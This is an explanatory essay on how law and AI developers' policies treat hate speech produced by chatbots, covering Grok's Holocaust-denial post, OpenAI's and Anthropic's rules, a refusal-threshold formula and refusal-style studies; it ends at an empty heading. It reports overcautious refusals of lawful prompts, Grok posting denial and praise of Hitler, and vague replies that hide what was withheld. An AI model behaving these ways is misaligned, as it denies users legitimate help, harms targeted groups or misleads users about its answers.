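French prosecutors have begun to investigate a chatbot's output as a possible crime. In November 2025 Grok posted in French on X that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Government ministers and human rights groups reported the post, and the Paris prosecutor's office added it to an existing investigation of X. Grok later posted a correction. In February 2026 investigators searched X's offices in Paris, and the prosecutors named denial of crimes against humanity among the suspected offences,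 along with offences involving sexual images. They summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. X denied wrongdoing.

The February search did not settle who, if anyone, is criminally responsible when a chatbot denies the Holocaust in public. French press offences require someone who published or wrote the words. X distributed the post and xAI built the system, but perhaps nobody at either company knew of the post before it appeared. The philosophers who disagree about whether a chatbot has a speaker behind it are discussing much the same problem.

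### European Union regulation

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) regulates how online services respond to illegal content. It does not define hate speech, and relies on EU and member state law to determine what is illegal. Services that host users' content must let people report illegal material, and they risk liability if they ignore illegal material they learn about. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content. X is one of these platforms, so it must consider what Grok posts there.

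A private conversation with a separate agent is harder to classify, because the agent generates text rather than only storing what users post. An agent that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold.

The EU's AI Act (2024) doesn't ban hateful output. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content so that machines can detect it. Such a mark might help a platform trace a batch of fabricated comments, but it wouldn't reassure someone who saw one in print. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. An explanatory recital lists the dissemination of illegal, false or discriminatory content among those risks. Developers therefore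 have a reason to test for hateful output, but the Act doesn't specify which requests they must decline.

### The United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most hate speech from government restriction. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The amendment also does not protect threats or some discriminatory harassment at work. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Matal v. Tam* (2017) that there is no general exception for speech that demeans a race or religion. An American developer may therefore offer an agent that writes demeaning leaflets. It may also offer one that refuses, because the amendment restricts only the government.

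It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does, leaving the question open at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, which makes role-playing chatbots.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information loses that protection. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by an AI system would not be protected, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. A developer presumably has a stronger claim to protection when its agent repeats or translates text that a user or website supplied than when the agent writes its own.

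Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates, required its users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the site's use of those answers, because the site had helped to develop them, but did protect it for whatever users typed into an open comment box. Whether Section 230 applies rarely comes up for hate speech, because lawful text gives nobody a reason to sue. It matters more for threats, defamation and discriminatory advertisements.

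American law therefore leaves the decision whether a model should write a demeaning leaflet almost entirely to the developer, while German law would punish many people who distributed it. A developer with users in both countries can write separate rules for each or apply one stricter rule everywhere.

### OpenAI's rule

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) forbids OpenAI's models to generate hateful content that targets protected groups, including slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. It names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and ends the list with "etc." The rule has root authority, so neither an operator nor a user can switch it off. It still applies, for example, when a comedy app's system prompt asks for racist jokes.

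The rule has an exception for references to hateful content and depictions of it "from an objective point of view". Both need a critical, analytical or otherwise educational context and must not endorse or legitimise the hatred. This protects historians and probably moderators, but it protects novelists less clearly. OpenAI lists artistic contexts among the exceptions to its rule on erotica and gore, but not in its rule on hate. A mob's dialogue in a novel about a lynching isn't objective, and making it objective would weaken the novel. An agent could treat the whole book as critical of the mob, but the text of the rule doesn't clearly permit that.

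OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenage users, false premises and how a model describes its own abilities. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised the document around five values so that models can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, compared the new edition with an earlier one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

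Mowshowitz also found no change to what OpenAI calls its red lines, high-level commitments which include that its models should never facilitate persecution. A new note in the October 2026 edition prohibits the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task, so an agent that may not write a hateful leaflet should not ask another program to write it. The wording of the hate rule may still have changed, so a developer who wants to copy the rule should take it from the new edition. The examples below come from the October 2025 edition.

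Models also may not fully follow their developers' published rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI included a similar warning with the 2025 edition.

### What OpenAI's examples add

OpenAI illustrates the rule with short exchanges, some of which it labels as violations. In one exchange, a user says he likes to taunt a boy at school for being gay and has run out of ideas. The agent declines to write taunts about anyone's identity and offers to suggest jokes that put nobody down. In another, a user asks for a list of reasons to put Christians in camps. The agent declines and offers to discuss religion's role in public life or the history of religious persecution.

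The request about Christians shows that the rule protects people based on a trait, regardless of how vulnerable they are. Christians are a majority in many of the places where people use ChatGPT, but the rule covers them just as it covers a persecuted minority. The rule is easier to apply this way, because the agent does not have to decide which groups are weak enough to deserve protection. But it does not account for a difference that matters to Waldron's argument, since contempt for a secure majority seldom makes its members doubt their standing.

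Insults unrelated to a protected trait come under a separate rule against gratuitous abuse, which users can override. In OpenAI's example, a professor who describes himself as short and balding asks the agent to mock him, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. The professor has consented to the joke and is its only target, and neither height nor baldness is on the list of protected traits.

In OpenAI's example about conversion therapy, which tries to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, the user asks for a paragraph arguing that the practice is outdated and harmful. The agent writes it, cites the view of major medical bodies, and adds that it is criticizing the practice and not condemning any religion or group. OpenAI again counts a refusal as a violation. The United Nations similarly distinguishes believers from their doctrines.

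OpenAI's example about quotation appears under its rule on violent extremism. A user asks for a piece of propaganda that likens an ethnic group to parasites, and an explanation of why it is harmful. In the approved reply, the agent quotes a slogan from an antisemitic leaflet of the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. In the reply marked as a violation, the agent quotes the same slogan, dates it and says that it was common at the time. Both replies mention the slogan without using it, so OpenAI requires the agent to add critical framing even when it quotes and dates the material. This suits a user who asked for an explanation, but it would suit a historian less well if she asked for a table of forty slogans and got a condemnation beside each one.

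OpenAI's rules do not allow a model to write new propaganda, even with a disclaimer. If a user requests a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the Islamic State group, OpenAI treats it as a violation to disown the group's views and then supply the pamphlet. The approved reply instead describes in general terms how such pamphlets work and how communities can resist them. A user could delete a disclaimer as easily as the quotation marks around an old slogan, but the pamphlet would be new material.

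These examples have fairly obvious answers. Hardly anyone thinks an agent should supply a bully with taunts, so that example is little help in deciding whether to give a gay comedian the same joke for his act. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about many of the examples OpenAI added in October 2026. He says their answers are overdetermined, meaning that several reasons support each one, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when the reasons conflict.

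### Two room advertisements

In two less obvious examples from OpenAI, a user asks for an advertisement for a fun, active flatmate to share a home in Brooklyn. When the request ends with "no white people", the agent should write the advertisement without the exclusion and explain that it would be discriminatory. The other request ends with "no parents", which the agent should include, and refusing would violate OpenAI's rules.

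The Spec treats the two advertisements differently because OpenAI places the one about white people under the hate rule, which protects race, and the one about parents under the weaker rule against abuse. Neither advertisement contains a slur or an insult; at most, "no white people" demeans by implication. OpenAI evidently applies the hate rule to discrimination as well, although the rule's text covers only hateful, demeaning and dehumanising language. Someone who trained a filter on the text alone could easily miss that OpenAI includes discrimination.

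The US Fair Housing Act (1968, with later amendments) forbids any advertisement for the sale or rental of a dwelling that indicates a preference or limitation based on any of seven grounds. One is familial status, which mainly means living with a child under eighteen.

| Trait | Named in OpenAI's hate rule (2025) | Named in the Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes |
| Colour | No | Yes |
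| Religion | Yes | Yes |
| Sex or gender | Yes, as gender | Yes, as sex |
| Disability | Yes | Yes |
| National origin | No | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No |
| Familial status | No | Yes |
| Other traits | Left open by "etc." | No |

Under the Act's wording, "no parents" is as suspect as "no white people", at least if the user means to exclude people who would bring children. The Act exempts some small owner-occupied buildings, but not from its ban on discriminatory advertisements. However, in 2012 the appeals court that had ruled against Roommates.com held that the Act does not cover choosing someone to share one's own home. Under that reading, the Act forbids neither advertisement. The court's rulings do not bind courts in New York, which also has state and city laws against housing discrimination.

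Federal housing law therefore gives no clear reason for treating the two requests differently, but there is a moral one. People have long used racial exclusion to mark others as inferior, while someone who doesn't want to live with a toddler need not think less of the toddler's mother. That difference is a sensible ground for a rule on hate speech. It doesn't make the second advertisement lawful, though, and OpenAI describes root rules as partly a means of keeping models from violating laws. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 edition puts more emphasis on that purpose. An agent could meet both concerns by writing the "no parents" advertisement and adding a one-sentence warning that housing law may restrict it.

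### Whether users may have hateful text translated

OpenAI also has a root rule requiring its models to comply with limited requests to transform text the user has supplied, even if the result would normally be off limits. Its examples include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying and correcting grammar. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the text gains little from having it in another form, that many other tools can translate or check spelling, and that content moderators and annotators need such help. The agent may work only with what the user has pasted in, and may not add disallowed material, fill gaps or fetch the text from a link.

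This exception may not cover the moderator's case, because it names only "restricted or sensitive content", and OpenAI says that it overrides no other policy. Restricted content includes people's private data and instructions for weapons. OpenAI's examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore. It does not state whether hateful content belongs to either category.

There is a good case for counting hate speech as sensitive content under OpenAI's Model Spec. The hate rule follows the heading on sensitive content, between the rules on erotica and transformation. Content moderation, which OpenAI gives as a legitimate use, also involves reading hate speech. The case against is that OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted and sensitive content, while its hate rule allows education and analysis, which look very much like good causes. But the introduction to sensitive content allows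 educational contexts too, so the Spec is inconsistent on this point on either reading.

The moderator may not need the exception. Her translation refers to hateful content in an analytical context, which the hate rule itself permits, particularly if the operator's system prompt explains her work. A user who pastes in a hateful leaflet and asks the agent to correct the spelling, without explaining why, has no such context. If the exception covers hateful content, the agent may correct the leaflet, provided it adds nothing. If not, the hate rule applies and the agent should decline.

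OpenAI's general rule is that when two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. An agent that saw a conflict here would refuse to translate a slogan for the woman who found it on the door of her mosque. OpenAI can hardly intend that. The exception is probably best read as covering translation, summary and classification of hateful text, but not requests to make it more persuasive, because those require new hateful content. Grammar correction is harder to place, because OpenAI lists it as permitted but it can make a crude leaflet fit to print. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one example.

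A user who stays within the Spec may still face sanctions for what he does with the result. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November, warn that people who break the company's rules or get around its safeguards may lose access. OpenAI also says in the Spec that it may block requests or watch for unusual activity at the system level. For example, software that monitors accounts can detect that one user has had a leaflet translated into thirty languages, even if each request looks harmless on its own.

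### Claude's constitution and the choice between rules and judgement

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relies much more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026, contains a short list of hard constraints that no instruction or argument can override. They cover areas such as weapons capable of mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure, illegitimate seizures of power and sexual material involving children. Hate speech is not on the list. For nearly everything else, Claude is supposed to weigh the benefits of a response against its possible harms.

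The considerations Anthropic lists for this weighing include how likely, severe, and widespread the harm would be, whether the same material is freely available, whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone else cause it, and how vulnerable the people involved are. Education, creative work, and the equal and fair treatment of individuals also count. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send the same message, since Claude's way of responding works more like a policy than a single choice. This reasoning is close to the argument from scale.

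Under this approach, the novelist has a much better chance of getting her dialogue. Anthropic gives the example of a writer who wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, where Claude has to weigh creative value against possible misuse. Claude would also have grounds to decline a request for a hundred insulting comments about one minority, because the likely harm is greater and the benefit smaller. But similar requests may get different answers, and nobody can predict exactly which ones Claude will refuse. The constitution also protects users from some operator instructions, including those to discriminate against them illegally. The people a leaflet demeans usually aren't users, so their protection depends on how Claude weighs the harms and benefits.

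Anthropic's usage policy is stricter than the constitution might suggest. The version in effect from September 2025 prohibits customers from using Claude to incite violence or hateful behaviour, or to promote discrimination against people because of protected attributes. The policy governs what customers may do with Claude, while the constitution guides Claude's replies when Claude cannot know what customers will do.

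Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Resistance to manipulation matters for hate speech because a user who wants a hateful leaflet can falsely claim to need it for a novel, a research project or a sick relative. A rule that makes no allowance for fiction removes the reason to claim that the leaflet is for a novel. OpenAI writes down even its weaker defaults partly because a model that derived every answer from general principles would be harder to predict.

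A fixed rule leads to errors in cases its writers did not foresee. If OpenAI's agent refuses the novelist because the hate rule has no exception for art, neither she nor the operator of her writing software can correct the mistake. If the rule had less authority, the operator might have prevented the refusal by explaining that its customers write fiction.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, a gap he thinks has widened. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because OpenAI's agent also needs judgement to apply the hate rule. It has to decide whether a text demeans anybody and whether the context is educational. However, it may not decide that a text is hateful but that the benefits justify composing it, whereas Claude may, at least in principle.

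For a general-purpose agent, a fixed rule seems best suited to the clearest cases, such as new text that dehumanises a group and is not for fiction, teaching or research. Few honest users need such text, so a strict rule would hinder few of them. Quotation, translation, fiction and satire vary too much for a fixed rule.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, last revised in December 2024, bans content that facilitates hatred or hate speech. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. Under the more specific guidelines for its Gemini app, the app should not produce statements that dehumanise people, or that advocate discrimination against them, because of a legally protected characteristic. Relying on the law makes the list of characteristics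 more definite within any one country, but the list can differ between countries.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on leaked internal rules for Meta's chatbots. The rules prohibited hate speech in general but let a chatbot create statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. In one example, the chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Dehumanising language was still prohibited. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it was revising it, though its public explanation concentrated on passages about children. The paragraph about intelligence would clearly violate OpenAI's rule, which bars demeaning language. A rule against hate speech can therefore still allow denigration, and users of an agent may have no way of finding out whether it does.

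xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy has no separate section on hate speech. It lets users use the service as they see fit, as long as they obey the law, do no harm and respect the company's safeguards. Users could not tell from the policy whether Grok would write a demeaning but lawful leaflet. Grok's later posts praising Hitler suggest that people at xAI may also have been unsure what it would write.

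### The complaint that company rules are vague

In February 2024 Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, compared the policies of six chatbot providers, including OpenAI and Google, with the human rights standards in Article 19. They concluded that the companies' rules on hate speech and misinformation were too vague and broad. A policy that bans "hateful" content without defining it fails the test of legality, since users cannot tell what it forbids. If it also bans speech far milder than incitement, it is hard to defend as necessary.

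The two researchers then gave the chatbots 140 prompts on contentious but lawful subjects, and the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of them. All of the chatbots declined to write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sports, but most would write one in favour. This is more troubling than the overall rate, because a rule that protects people from hatred should not decide which side of a policy debate gets help. However, the figures come from a single round of prompts in early 2024, describe models that the companies have since replaced, and depend on the researchers' choice of subjects. *That Violates My Policies*, the think tank's follow-up of October 2025, covered the laws of six jurisdictions and tested eight newer models, which it found more willing to answer such prompts.

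The criticism of the policies remains more relevant than the refusal rates. OpenAI's rule of October 2025 does fairly well on the test of legality because it is public, names the main traits and gives worked examples. But OpenAI notes that the public Spec may not include every detail, and refers elsewhere in the document to policies it keeps private. The rule also ends its list of protected groups with "etc.", which is hard to justify in a rule with root authority.

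A year after the first report, OpenAI moved in the direction the critics wanted. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published that February, the company committed itself to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping safeguards against real harm. It attributed the revision to outside feedback and its own research, but did not reply directly to the think tank. Promising intellectual freedom also doesn't mean accepting that its rules must satisfy Article 19. The October 2025 edition offers more useful evidence of a change because it includes examples that mark refusals as violations, and anyone can give a model the same requests and see whether it complies.

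## Deciding on a request and wording the reply

Someone still has to apply a published rule to particular messages. It may be the model itself, an engineer who writes the model's instructions or a reviewer who checks its replies. They will agree more often if they consider the same questions in the same order:

1. Would the output contain hateful content at all?
2. Would the agent compose, reproduce, transform or endorse that content?
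3. Would the output use the hateful words or mention them?
4. What purposes would the people who send this message plausibly have?
5. What does the operator's setting change?
6. How much harm would the output add to what the user already has?
7. Can the agent meet the legitimate part of the request without the hateful part?

It helps to settle as many requests as possible using the early questions, which concern text that anyone can inspect, because the later ones require guesses about people the agent cannot see.

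### What each question settles

An agent should judge whether its reply would contain hateful content separately from whether the user's message does. People quote a slur to ask where it came from, or paste in a threatening post to ask how to report it. An agent should help them, because it can do so without writing anything hateful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) formalizes this distinction. For an input x, t(x) = 1 if the text is toxic, and g(x) = 1 if the instruction is one that the model should not follow, such as a request to endorse hate. A refusal is false whenever g(x) = 0, even if t(x) = 1. Conversely, a politely worded message can ask for a hateful answer.

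The agent next identifies which of the four kinds of release the user is requesting, because the reasons for supplying hateful text vary so much between them. If the request is to endorse a hateful claim, the agent can decline at this point without considering the later questions. The verb in the request is a poor guide to distinguishing the other kinds. For example, a user who asks an agent to "expand" a two-line insult into a page is asking it to compose, even though he has supplied a text.

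Whether the output uses hateful words or only mentions them depends partly on the surrounding text. An agent can test how much by imagining the passage posted on a lamp post without that text. A slogan from a museum catalogue would probably still look like an old slogan, but a monologue newly written for a novel might pass for a new leaflet. Mention is a stronger reason to supply the words if readers would still recognise it as mention when the passage is copied without its context.

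An agent rarely knows why a particular person is asking, but it can consider who tends to send such a message, as Anthropic recommends to Claude. An honest user may then be turned away because of what other people do. The agent can reduce that unfairness by paying attention to the details of the request. For example, a request to translate one post and match it to a platform's numbered policy categories comes mostly from professional moderators. Anyone can claim to be a moderator, but fewer people would make up details this specific. If the purpose would change the answer, the agent can also ask, although a user who wants a hateful leaflet will soon learn which answers work.

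The operator's setting affects who is likely to be asking and where the output will go. A publisher's drafting tool has a higher share of novelists among its users than a general chatbot. An agent that posts directly to a public feed reaches people who didn't ask for its output. Operators also have contracts and billing details, which make it easier for a developer to hold them to their claims than to hold an anonymous user to theirs. This is a reason to give an operator's description of its users more weight than a user's self-description, within the limits of the developer's rule.

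The agent should judge a request by the harm its output would add, since someone who pastes in a hateful leaflet already has it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine everyday tasks by how much they rely on the user's text. Translating, polishing and summarising rely on it heavily. Extending a text, explaining it or turning it into a story draws partly on the model's own knowledge, and writing new posts on the same topic draws mostly on that knowledge. The agent usually adds more harm when it relies less on the user's text, though polishing is an exception when it makes a leaflet more persuasive.

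Chu and colleagues think that the user having supplied the harmful text excuses very little. They argue that a morally conscious person who finds harmful material in an otherwise harmless task stops and reports it, and that a model should show similar awareness. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also mention a man convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda, partly by translating extremist books and videos for a website. The argument works well for instructions for building a weapon, which are dangerous in any language. It works less well for a hateful post, where a lot depends on the purpose of the translation. The convicted man was translating for a website's readers, but the moderator is the person a conscientious translator would report the post to.

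Before refusing, the agent should check whether it can meet only the legitimate part of the request. If a man asks for an angry letter about parking outside a mosque, with insults to the worshippers, the agent can leave out the insults and still write a forceful complaint about parking. This check comes last because the agent has to know what the request is for before it can tell which parts are needed. A translation for a moderator, for example, has to include the insults in the original, because quietly removing them would misinform her.

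### A threshold for refusing

Purposes, added harm and lost benefit can be combined in a simple calculation. Suppose the agent must either meet a request in full or refuse it. Let p be the chance that the person asking would misuse the output, H the harm that misuse would add, and B the benefit that a legitimate asker would lose through a refusal. Supplying the text causes an expected harm of pH. Refusing costs (1 − p)B on average, because a proportion 1 − p of the askers are legitimate. Refusing is therefore better when

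pH > (1 − p)B.

Adding pB to both sides gives p(H + B) > B, so the agent should refuse when

p > B / (H + B).

The numbers in this example are invented. If H is 20 times B, the threshold is 1/21, so the agent should refuse if more than one asker in 21 would misuse the text. If H is smaller, the agent can accept a greater chance of misuse.

| Invented example | H as a multiple of B | Refuse if p exceeds |
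|---|---|---|
| A hundred new comments insulting a local minority | 20 | 4.8% |
| A new monologue for a racist character | 5 | 16.7% |
| A translation of a leaflet the user supplied | 1 | 50% |
| A neutral summary of the same leaflet | 0.25 | 80% |

In the last two rows, H excludes the leaflet's own harm, because the user could distribute the original without any help. H also excludes harm that people could do with hateful text available elsewhere. If half of the people who would misuse the hundred comments could easily get them elsewhere, H falls from 20 times B to 10 times B, and the threshold rises to 1/11, about 9.1%.

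The calculation also shows why an agent should look for a partial answer. In the example of the hundred comments, the benefit B is 1, the harm H is 20 and the chance of misuse is 10%. Supplying everything yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which is worse than the 0 from refusing. If a partial answer keeps 80% of the benefit and causes 5% of the harm, it yields 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, which is better than either.

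Nobody knows the true values of p, H and B. A developer might estimate p from samples of past conversations, but the estimate will go out of date if people who want hateful text learn which requests succeed. H is even harder to estimate because there is no agreed unit for comparing a family's fear with a novelist's lost time. The formula is more useful for comparing requests than for deciding a single one. Reviewers who disagree can at least use it to find out whether they disagree about p, H or B.

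A deeper objection is that the people who benefit are not the people who are harmed. In this calculation, small benefits to enough users can outweigh any harm to the people the text targets. A rights-based view rejects that trade-off for some outputs. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of good results and are not weighed against those results. Suppose someone asks for a flyer urging neighbours to drive a named Roma family out of their street. Even if nearly everyone who sent such a request only wanted to see what the agent would do, their curiosity would be a poor reason to expose the family to the few who would use the flyer. On a rights-based view, the agent should refuse without estimating p.

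Rights can also be a reason to supply text. A woman who asks what the slogan on her mosque door means has a strong claim to understand a possible threat against her, and that claim is no weaker because other people misuse translations. A rule could therefore decide the answer in advance for a narrow class of outputs, such as new incitement against identifiable people, and the agent could decide the rest by weighing p, H and B. A fixed rule ignores context, but this matters less when the class is narrower.

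### Eight requests

| Request | Kind of release | Default reply | Do reasonable judges differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for a moderator | Transformed; mention | Translate everything faithfully | Very little |
| Removing abuse from a post | Transformed; often nothing hateful remains | Rewrite it and say what is missing | Yes, if the claim itself is hateful |
| A racist character in a novel | Composed; mention | Write dialogue that belongs to the scene | Yes |
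| Annotated historical propaganda | Reproduced; mention | Quote it with source, date and notes | Only about length |
| Synthetic examples for a detector | Composed in bulk; mention | Supply in a vetted research product, otherwise offer other help | Yes |
| A joke about the user's own group | Composed; use, if hateful at all | Write one that would be acceptable from anyone | Yes |
| Talking points from a Holocaust-denying article | Transformed; mention that easily becomes use | Summarise the claims with attribution and rebuttal | Yes |
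| A question that presupposes a conspiracy | Endorsed, if answered as asked | Correct the premise and answer what remains | Mostly about tone |

The moderator's translation is the easiest case. Her employer's system prompt makes misuse unlikely, and any softening would mislead her, so if the post calls a group vermin, the translation should too. The agent can also point out coded insults that she would otherwise miss. In a general-purpose app, the same request with no explanation comes from a more mixed group, including a few propagandists who want their posts in a second language. Translating a single post is still worthwhile, because most people who ask have good reasons and the text already exists.

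Im and colleagues treat all ordinary requests to remove abuse from a post as admissible, and refusing them, as many models sometimes do, obstructs people who are trying to be more civil. The edit is easy when the post has a point apart from the abuse, such as a complaint about a landlord that includes an ethnic slur. But some posts express only contempt, and the researchers' instruction was to preserve the original meaning. A polite version of the claim that an ethnic group are born thieves is still hateful, and more websites will publish it. The agent should probably keep whatever complaint it can find, leave out the claim about the group and tell the user that it did so. Some judges would reply that the user asked only for politeness, and that making the internet less rude would be an improvement even if some rudeness remained.

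A novelist needs lines that sound like her villain. The best ones tend to be hard to reuse elsewhere, because they refer to people and events in the story and other characters interrupt them. A three-page speech with no names in it adds little to a chapter and could be used as a pamphlet. An agent can therefore write the scene and keep the speech short. Judges disagree about slurs. Some think the novelist can easily add them herself, while others think a mob that never uses one is historically inaccurate and that the agent should not leave her to finish its work. If the harm from misuse (H) is five times the benefit from legitimate use (B), a ratio invented for illustration, the agent should write the monologue unless more than about one in six people asking for it would misuse it.

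With annotated propaganda, accuracy is a bigger worry than misuse. A teacher who asks for the text of a 1930s poster wants the real text, and a model that recites from memory may get it wrong. If it invents a slogan and gives it a false date, it has produced new propaganda, even if the notes are good. The agent should quote a source it can name, or say that it is unsure of the wording.

Engineers who build hate speech detectors need hateful examples, and published collections supply many of them. Im and colleagues used three English collections with roughly 12,000 to 20,000 posts each, and a Korean one with about 140,000. But such collections may lack recent coded language or posts in less widely spoken languages. When Chu and colleagues wanted harmful text in chosen categories, they had a model without safeguards write 2,500 passages, and a moderation tool flagged 1,357 of them as harmful.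 A refusal from a mainstream agent would evidently not have stopped them. When people have such alternatives, a refusal prevents less harm and also blocks less useful work.

Chu and colleagues also made up an ethnic group for some of their tasks, to avoid offending a real one. An agent could do this for an engineer, but a user can replace the invented name in seconds, and a detector trained on posts about an invented group may miss stereotypes about real groups. A developer could instead reserve bulk examples for operators whose research it has checked, and have its general-purpose app offer labelling guidelines or harmless posts that a crude filter would flag by mistake. Researchers without institutional backing will reasonably find this unfair.

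When a user wants a joke about his own group, the agent can consider whether the joke would still be acceptable if he were lying about belonging to it. A deaf comedian might want material about hearing people who respond to his deafness by shouting, which would be acceptable from anyone. A joke whose whole point is that deaf people are stupid would be unacceptable even from him. Many people accept jokes that play affectionately on a stereotype, but only from insiders. If the agent trusts users who say they are insiders, it will sometimes write such a joke for a bully. That is usually a better error than treating comedians from minorities as suspects, because a single mild joke does limited harm, unless the conversation suggests that the user is targeting someone.

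Suppose a user pastes in an article denying the Holocaust and asks for talking points. The user has supplied the claims, but talking points are meant to persuade, so they drop the article's clumsy passages and keep what works in an argument. The request could come from a denier or from a student preparing to debate one. A list that attributes the claims to the article and gives the evidence against each one serves the student better than talking points would, and is of little use to the denier. Judges may differ about an archivist who wants a plain summary for a catalogue. The threshold for objecting to a neutral summary of supplied text is high, and her catalogue doesn't need a rebuttal, so the agent should give her the summary without one.

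The last request is a question, such as why members of a certain religion secretly control the banks. An agent that offers reasons endorses the conspiracy even if it uses no hateful words. An agent that refuses leaves the user with the belief and perhaps a new grievance. The agent should say the premise is false, explain who owns and regulates banks, and describe where the myth came from. Hardly anyone would defend answering the question as asked, but people disagree about whether to call the premise antisemitic or racist straight away, or to begin with the facts and assume the user has merely repeated something he heard.

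### Forms of refusal

An agent that withholds hateful text still has to reply. If a user asks for a leaflet that opposes a planned mosque and demeans Muslims, the agent can give a bare refusal, saying only that it can't help. It can add a reason, for instance that it doesn't write text demeaning people for their religion. It can give partial help by writing the leaflet about traffic and building height, without the contempt. It can offer an alternative, such as an explanation of how to object to a planning application. Or it can answer with counterspeech, for example by giving crime figures if the user claims that mosques attract criminals. The agent can also combine these forms, for instance by declining in one sentence and then offering a leaflet about traffic.

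A bare refusal is quick, makes no assumptions about the user and gives him nothing to argue with, but it doesn't tell an honest user what to change. Giving a reason does, although a dishonest user can use it to rephrase the request. Partial help and alternatives serve the honest user best when the agent has understood what he needs. Jewish Journal's *The Algorithm Knows* (2026) reports that evaluators at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, did not give full credit to a bare refusal.

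Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how users judge different forms of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. Participants chose topics, and before seeing each reply they read a question and a benign or malicious motive to imagine having. For example, one question asked for classic jokes, and the motive was either to compile a light-hearted book or to find jokes to turn against certain groups. Some replies answered in full. Others simply refused, refused with a reason, or refused and offered an alternative ("redirection"). The rest gave what the researchers call partial compliance, a deliberately vague answer that never admits to withholding anything.

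All four did worse than a full answer. The table shows the average difference from a full answer on seven-point scales. Lower scores are worse, except for frustration.

| Reply in the study by Zheng and colleagues | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
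| Refusal with an alternative | −2.79 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Vague answer | −1.42 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that partial compliance is the best way to refuse, but their transparency scores are a reason for caution. Participants rated the vague answer as the most transparent of the four, although it was the only one designed to hide that the model was holding something back. They apparently did not notice the omission, and a moderator who received a vague translation might not either. She would then decide about a post based on a text she wrongly believed to be complete. Anthropic wants Claude to make clear when it is not fully helping, and not to pass off a weaker answer as its best. An agent can honestly give partial help by doing what it can and stating what it left out. The study did not test that kind of reply. The closest one it tested was the refusal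 with an alternative, which users liked much less than the vague answer, so users may like an agent somewhat less for being honest.

The ratings also measure what the asker wants, which isn't the same as what an agent owes to other people. The imagined motive by itself explained almost none of the variation in judgements of ethical appropriateness (0.04%), while the form of the reply explained about 22%. People who imagined a malicious motive still preferred a full answer, and they preferred it to the vague answer by a wider margin than when the motive was benign. People asked to imagine being a troll presumably dislike replies that get in their way, and the people a troll would insult gave no ratings.

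The test questions were neutrally worded and the replies contained no harmful content, so the study does not show how people react when an agent declines to write a racist leaflet. Zheng and colleagues also could not confirm that participants stayed in their assigned roles, and they tested single replies rather than conversations. The findings on giving reasons are probably the ones that best carry over to such refusals. Participants rated refusals with a reason about 1.5 points higher for transparency and about 0.9 points higher for appropriateness than bare refusals, and giving a reason takes the agent one sentence.

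### Whether counterspeech changes minds

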